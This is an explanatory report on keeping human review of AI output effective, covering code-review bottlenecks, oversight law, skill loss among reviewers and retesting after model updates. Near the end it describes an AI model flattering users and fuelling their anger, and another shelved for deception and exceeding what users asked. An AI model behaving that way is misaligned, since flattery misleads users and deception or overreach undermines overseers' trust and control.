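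Amazon denies that it introduced such a rule. In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its claims. Some accounts, such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, still present the sign-off rule as fact and leave out the denial.

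Amazon does seem to have tightened its approvals. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers changing those systems had to get two people to review their work, document the change in an internal tool and pass automatic reliability checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial. The two are compatible because the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether or not anyone used AI, so it wasn't a new requirement specifically for engineers who work with AI tools.

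### What a senior engineer's signature can catch

Whatever Amazon decided, other organisations will consider a rule like the one the newspaper described, and these outages are a good test of it. The change on 5 March skipped the existing approval process, so requiring another signature would not have helped unless the software blocked changes without one.

The incident involving the wiki is harder to judge. A senior engineer who knew that the page was out of date might have stopped it, and long experience of a company's systems is the best reason to ask a senior person. But one who didn't know would have seen a sensible change that matched the company's instructions. The rule might not have applied anyway, since the engineer who made the change took advice from an AI tool but did not use code it had written. Correcting the wiki, or having the tool show the date of the page it used, would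 address the cause.

Senior engineers are better placed to notice that a small change affects a service many others depend on, or repeats a design that failed years ago. They can also say no to a hurried colleague. They are much less likely to predict how a change will behave under the traffic of a whole shopping site. To limit that risk, an organisation can release the change in stages and have the system reverse it automatically if errors rise. Amazon's explanation supports this kind of fix, because the company said its systems had allowed one team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have had.

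Signing off work also takes time from the people who have the least to spare. Suppose a senior engineer signs off the work of five colleagues who each make 44 changes a month. That is about ten changes a working day, and reviewing them for 15 minutes each would take more than two and a half hours. A senior engineer with other duties will soon start approving some of them at a glance.

### When output doubles and reviewers don't

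The figure of 44 changes a month comes from a business software firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year using AI, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

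Developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers looked for signs that people were gaming the target and found little. The changes got bigger, not smaller, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. They estimate that AI adoption and use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI.

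The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer so had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half.

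These percentages understate how much the work changed. For every 100 changes the company used to make, about 11 had no human review. It now makes about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of them have no human review, nine times as many. The number of changes reviewers commented on also rose, from about 39 to 65, but they didn't keep up with the increase in changes.

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. In their account, the company kept up by letting work skip human review, not by reviewing faster. They recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads.

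The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, in which case the company was right to drop it.

But reversals are an incomplete measure of quality. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices a serious fault and undoing the change is the easiest remedy. If they write a repair instead, or nobody has found the fault yet, the fault isn't counted. The reversal rate also doesn't measure whether code has become harder to maintain. He et al. add that growing output dilutes the share of changes that are reversed, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. The number of reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level,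 but the number of changes rose faster. The insurer would have a similar problem if it judged its refusals by the number of successful appeals, because that would leave out customers who were wrongly refused and didn't appeal.

This was one company with generous AI budgets, so others may see a smaller increase in output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, changes with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review than other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. A manager who sees a similar gap should find out who is producing the unreviewed work before writing a rule for everyone.

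Many teams also use AI to help review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but the results do not suggest that this solves the problem of volume.

### What overseeing an agent involves

For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the researchers interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They found four kinds of oversight:

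- Before giving the agent a task, developers limited what it could do, for example by listing files or commands it must never delete or run.
- They planned the work with it and broke large tasks into small pieces.
- They occasionally watched it work.
- They reviewed the result.

Two of these happen before the agent starts, so an organisation that gives people time only to approve finished work leaves out much of the job. Live monitoring was rare. Most of the developers never looked closely at an agent's reasoning as it worked, perhaps because they gave it tasks small enough to check afterwards. One developer had asked another team to install an agent and had no say in which model it used, so he or she could review the code but had little control over the system producing it.

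Reviewing took longer than it might seem, because developers often felt they had to reread everything after the agent fixed a single fault. To save time, some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it. Some skimmed the output or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Passing a test doesn't validate the code, but experienced developers made this mistake many times a day. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That could work for a project with tests as thorough as Bun's.

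Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but a manager should still know which ones the staff are using, because some that are harmless in a prototype are dangerous in a payment system. One developer who had to explain the code to other teams read every line, while another let an agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews were in mid-2025, when agents did shorter tasks than they do now. Longer tasks would make it harder to watch agents and review their work.

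### Duties under EU and US rules

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

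Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use, so somebody needs the power to stop the system.

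Neither article applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed both. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain products that EU safety law regulates. The amendment did not change the wording of either article. However, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU rules protect people at least as well.

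Many delegated tasks fall outside these articles. The list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance but not summarising claims, so the insurer might have no duty under either article. Where the articles do apply, "necessary support" could reasonably include time, but Article 26 sets no limit on how many outputs one person may review in a day and no target for the share of errors they should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could be wrong but still followed it.

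US bank regulators started instead with the people who question a model. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. It said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The insurer's spot-checkers may have been competent, but they had no influence over whether the system stayed in use, and the manager had an incentive to believe it worked.

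The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or agents, which the OCC (2026), a co-issuer of the guidance, calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still cannot ignore the risks. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by a company that sells to banks, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, which tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) noted that the regulators planned to request information about generative AI and agents.

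The exclusion has some justification, because methods for validating a credit-scoring formula don't transfer easily to a system that writes free text. But it leaves a bank's newest and least familiar systems with the least specific guidance. Banks and insurers can still voluntarily apply the idea of effective challenge to such systems.

### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong people

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He compared what 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms require people to do with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing out that a person makes the final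 decision. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

Much of the evidence on how well reviewers detect errors supports Green, but the Swedish breast cancer screening trial does not. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, so the trial is a stronger argument against general pessimism about oversight than against his proposal. The EU's rules also don't rely on oversight alone, since high-risk systems must meet separate requirements for data and accuracy. If governments simply dropped oversight rules, some agencies would use the same flawed systems with nobody checking them.

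Public approval is reasonable to ask of a government that can stop someone's benefits, but it would be excessive for a company that wants to summarise meeting notes. Before the company relies on its reviewers, it could still adopt the middle part of Green's proposal by planting errors and measuring whether the reviewers catch them.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for a failure can fall on a person, such as a reviewer, who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its crew lost control. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes,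 although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Amazon's reply partly fits this pattern. It attributed the incident to a "user error", although by its own account the engineer had followed bad advice from a tool that had read an outdated page. But Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the error spread, and there is no sign that it punished the engineer.

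An obvious objection to Elish is that the person nearest the failure is sometimes at fault. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had a professional duty to look up the cases he cited. If nobody faced consequences for signing unchecked work, even fewer people would check it. Under a fair rule, blame would depend on whether a competent person could have caught the error with the information and time available. Planted errors also help to judge this. If the insurer's careful reviewers catch 45% of them, a reviewer who misses one real error has done nothing unusual, and the manager who relied on a single review has more to explain.

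### Who pays when a customer relies on a wrong answer

Customers don't have to work out which employee was at fault. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that gave the correct rule.

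In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The chatbot's link to another page of the site did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

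The ruling came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the tribunal had no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, so a company that lets a system answer its customers should expect to be liable for wrong answers much as it would be for a wrong web page.

The ruling does not settle whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. An organisation that wants its supplier to share such costs should put that in the contract before the rollout. It should also keep its test results and records of what reviewers checked, because a policy stating that "a human reviews all output" will be weak evidence on its own if a court asks whether the organisation took reasonable care.

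## Keeping the skills that checking needs

Time and authority don't help much if a reviewer can't tell whether a summary is complete. At the insurer, a competent reviewer knows enough about claims to expect a doctor's letter in an injury file. They can trace a statement in the summary to the page it came from and know where the system tends to fail, such as on scanned documents. They also need the judgement to abandon a bad summary and start again from the file, because correcting one wrong sentence may leave others based on the same mistake.

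A manager can teach clerks to trace statements in an afternoon and give them a list of known failures. Learning what an injury file should contain takes much longer, and using AI tools doesn't teach it. Someone who uses chatbots every day may write excellent instructions but still not notice what a summary leaves out, because the summary contains no clue to what is missing. Christopher Rudge spotted the false book in Deloitte's report because he knew his colleague's work. Knowing about language models would not have been enough.

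AI assistance can also make it hard to tell who has this knowledge. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game. Some had a coding agent that edited their program, and the others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. Everyone first took a quiz on web programming. Among the chatbot users, people with higher quiz scores built more accurate games. Among the agent users, weaker programmers built games as accurate as those of stronger programmers, but understood their own code less well. A manager who chooses reviewers by the quality of their AI-assisted work could easily choose people who lack the knowledge to check it.

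### Teaching people where a model fails

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn a model's weak points. Twenty participants decided, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, whether they would use an AI model to answer it. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its errors. All of them studied the descriptions, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

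An earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used the same descriptions and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues didn't measure this. The two results are compatible, because a person may realise that the model will get a question wrong and still not know the right answer.

An organisation should choose how to measure the lesson's value based on what its reviewers can do when they doubt a summary. If a clerk can pass a suspicious summary to a specialist, anticipating errors is useful in itself. If the clerk has to settle the claim alone, the insurer should count correct decisions, and by that measure the lesson may help very little.

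The lesson also made people worse at anticipating errors on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13 to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64 to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A useful warning therefore has to be easy to apply. "It leaves out scanned letters" works because any clerk can see whether a file contains a scan.

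Better models may have fewer weak topics to teach people about. Stringham and colleagues looked for topics in school mathematics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such topics for GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and one for the newer GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are now old, but if the trend continues, most of a good model's errors will fall outside any list of topics short enough to remember.

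### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best-known evidence that people lose these skills when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

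The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. Hurried doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they looked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes this missing record, but worries most about differences between the patients in the two periods, which statistical adjustment may not fully remove. Detection rates also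 fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those clinics had just had an unusually good three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same.

On days when the AI system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Someone who compared those days with the unaided days around them would have concluded that the system helped, although the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had it. (That drop could be due to chance.) Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such comparisons have exaggerated AI's benefit in earlier trials, but Zhou considers that hard to support without examining how each trial worked. Either way, an organisation should measure how well its staff do a job before the rollout, because their unaided work afterwards may no longer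 be a fair baseline.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less well-tested measure than the one used in the Polish study.

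| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In both groups, the differences between the first and last columns were small enough to be chance after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and the whole group had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden some harm.

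Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. This evidence does not justify telling experts that a few months with AI will ruin their skills.

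The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might be temporary. That is plausible, since the Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got into the habit of searching less thoroughly. If so, regular unaided work won't necessarily prevent the problem, because they did 47% of their examinations without AI during the period when their detection rate fell.

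### People who are still learning

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who haven't yet acquired a skill, though the harm depends on how they use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

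People who had used AI scored about 50%, compared with 65% for the others. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic's summary both give it as 17. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had caused them, while a typical AI user ran into one. Programmers without AI probably learned much of what they did by working through those errors. People who retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer and learned no more.

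Twelve of the AI users relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and average scores for different versions of this approach ranged from 24 to 39%. Another 12 asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written, and their averages ranged from 65 to 86%. People chose their own approach, so the second group may already have been more curious or more able. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio.

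People may learn even less from approving an agent's work than from questioning a chatbot. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, agent users could inspect every change before accepting it, but still did much worse than chatbot users on questions about their own program. When they had to extend it without the agent, they did little better, despite starting from a more accurate program. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored higher on a coding task, but two days later 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of their code, compared with 4% of those who worked without AI.

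Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the difference was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. The average effect in 14 other studies was also positive. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later without it.

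Most of the students in the essay experiment who used AI asked it to explain things. The handful who used it only to write for them handed in much better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This fits the results for the programmers and those in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people solving logic puzzles improved less when AI replaced their own reasoning. An organisation that wants its trainees to learn should encourage them to ask AI questions about their work, and be wary of letting it do the work for them.

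### Where the next reviewers will come from

Many professionals learned to judge work by doing the dull parts of it. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer corrects it heavily, and the junior rewrites it. The insurer's experienced clerks know that an injury file should contain a doctor's letter because they have read hundreds of such files. The insurer never had to pay for this training separately, because the clerks were settling claims as they learned. Once AI reads the files, the insurer has to budget for the training.

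Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the people monitoring automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A firm may not notice a similar loss for years, because its current reviewers are good and its trainees' AI-assisted work looks fine.

Using US payroll records, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The records can't prove that AI was the cause, and they measure employment rather than learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of the available statistics, which track how people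 use the skills they have much better than whether newcomers are acquiring any. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

An optimist would reply that new skills have replaced old ones before. Accounting software took over the calculations, and accountants moved on to advising clients about tax. Juniors might likewise learn to judge work by reviewing AI drafts from their first day. They would always have a patient tutor available, and they would see far more cases than their predecessors did.

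This depends on whether people can learn to judge work without having done it. The programming experiments suggest that approving finished work is a poor way to learn. Contractor and Reyes also mention a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Perhaps the seniors already knew enough to learn from a draft. But these experiments lasted only hours or weeks, and none gave juniors a course in reviewing, so people might still be able to learn to judge work they haven't done themselves.

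### Ways to keep skills up

Generative AI is too new for anyone to have compared ways of maintaining skills over several years, but aviation has faced the same problem for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. People who review AI output also rely on thinking skills of this kind.

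The US aviation regulator had already urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, where a mistake harms nobody. The insurer could copy both practices, and it has two further options:

| Option | What it maintains | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle one claim in 20 from the full file | Knowledge of what files contain | 25 hours a month | Staff may use the summary anyway |
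| Practise on old files with known errors | Noticing omissions | Perhaps two hours per clerk each quarter | Covers only errors that somebody thought to include |
| Rotate staff between reviewing and settling claims | Skills spread across more people | Slower work after each change | Each person spends less time getting good at either |
| Never delegate the most serious claims | Judgement where mistakes are worst | The whole saving on those claims | Little practice with ordinary files |

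At ten minutes a claim, the 25 hours are 5% of the time the summaries save each month. If clerks open the summary after settling a claim from the full file, the insurer can also use these claims to check how well the clerks and the system are doing. Given the Polish results, the insurer should measure whether clerks stay careful on unaided days, not assume it.

It would also need to make the summary unavailable for those claims. When Shen and Tamkin first piloted their experiment, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. Clerks with a backlog would have at least as much reason to use the summary against instructions.

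Trainees need much more unaided work than experienced staff. A new clerk who settles 300 claims from full files before seeing any summaries spends about 50 hours more than one who uses summaries from the start. The extra time is a small burden compared with years of employing a reviewer who doesn't know what a complete file looks like. Practice on files with known errors would be a good next step, because the clerk immediately learns what they missed, which they seldom learn from ordinary claims.

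### Skills that can lapse

Maintaining every old skill would use up much of the time AI saves. An organisation can safely let a skill go if people without it can still easily spot and fix mistakes, and if nobody needs it to judge the output. Shen and Tamkin make this distinction for programmers. Remembering the exact form of a command matters less than it used to, because programmers can quickly correct a mistake with a web search or an AI system. Reading code, finding faults and understanding how a library should work still matter, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

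By the same reasoning, the insurer's clerks can forget how to write an elegant one-page summary, and a researcher can forget how to format a bibliography. The clerks still need to know how to read a policy and decide what evidence a claim requires, but they don't all need to stay equally good at it. The insurer needs enough skilled readers to review the system's work, train newcomers and take over if somebody switches the system off.

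## Testing again after release

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, with the instructions it had, the cases it received and the people who used it. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold, even if nobody in the organisation decided to change anything.

The supplier may replace the model. A program set to use a supplier's "latest" model gets a different one after each update, so *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) advises programmers to request a dated version. A model's name may not be enough to identify it. In August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a new version in ChatGPT and the July version in Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). A firm that tested the model in one product and used it in the other would not have tested the version it used.

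The organisation can also cause the change. If the insurer asks for shorter summaries, the system may leave out the doctor's letter. If the system looks up cover in last year's policy handbook, it will get this year's policies wrong, much as the AI tool at Amazon gave bad advice from an outdated wiki. The insurer may start selling travel cover, whose claims are very different from those in the test. The clerks, who opened most files in the first month, may have stopped opening them by the sixth.

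### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

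OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it released the new version because of the users' reactions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the experts.

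A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured, among other things, how often people gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had added those same ratings to the model's training for this update, so the trial partly measured what the training had just rewarded. OpenAI had also tested several of the changes separately, and each looked beneficial, but it thinks that together they may have caused the model to flatter users.

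In OpenAI's defence, experts will sometimes feel uneasy about a good update, so vague unease is a weak reason to cancel a release. But there is still a strong reason to ask the experts for examples, because these can be tested. If a tester says the model is too agreeable, someone can give the old and new versions 200 bad business plans and count how many each one praises.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

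In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. The cancellation fits the 2025 promise, though OpenAI might have cancelled the model anyway. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the same model had become less lazy. A customer who assumes that a newer version is better at everything could easily be wrong.

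### Faults that suppliers' tests did not reveal

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic accidentally began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. The share was 0.8% at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in late August. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

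Users began complaining about the quality of Claude's output in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes. Its tests had not shown the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy to reveal small changes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. There were three bugs, and they produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

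The model had not changed, so requesting a dated version would not have protected anyone. The fault also affected customers unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too, so one customer could get a string of poor answers while most others noticed nothing. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the live system and build better tools for tracing complaints.

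It had a similar problem the next spring, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March 2026 it reduced the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, but users preferred the better answers.
- On 26 March it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff.
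- On 16 April it told the agent to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between steps to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. None affected organisations that used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface and wrote their own instructions. An organisation that buys a finished product gets the supplier's instructions as well as its model, and the supplier can change either.

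Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions and removes lines one at a time to measure what each does. If a change might reduce quality, Anthropic waits before releasing it, then releases it gradually. It also promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers get. The insurer should likewise test the exact program on its clerks' computers, because a result from the supplier's demonstration website may not apply to it.

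Complaints don't always mean that the system has got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team spent a week investigating complaints that Codex had got worse. The team found no single large fault. Older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug made answers switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But people had also connected more tools to Codex, and more of their sessions ran so long that it had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. Each summary made its work worse. A firm whose staff have moved on to harder tasks may get the same complaints about a system that hasn't changed.

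### A monitoring routine

The insurer can't inspect its supplier's servers, but it can watch what comes out of them. A reasonable routine has four parts:

1. **A fixed set of past cases.** The insurer keeps perhaps 200 old claims with agreed correct answers, including every kind of failure it has already had, and reruns them at every change it knows about.
2. **A random sample of live output.** Each week somebody compares a random selection of new summaries with their full files. This can expose changes that nobody announced and cases that didn't exist when the insurer chose the fixed set.
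3. **A route for complaints.** Clerks and customers need an easy way to report a bad result. Each report should record the date, the file and the version of the system, so that someone can compare it with a dated list of changes. Anthropic's staff did not at first connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change they had made that day.
4. **Events that require a new test.** The insurer decides in advance which events these are, because a busy manager can always find a reason to put a test off.

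The fixed set is more sensitive than its size suggests, because the old and new versions process the same files. Suppose the new version gets ten summaries wrong that the old one got right, and corrects two that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The insurer should also run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance. The set goes out of date, and people gradually adjust the system to suit it, so the insurer should add new cases every few months and keep some of them from whoever writes the instructions.

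| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or tools | Rerun the fixed set before release, then audit extra live output for a few weeks |
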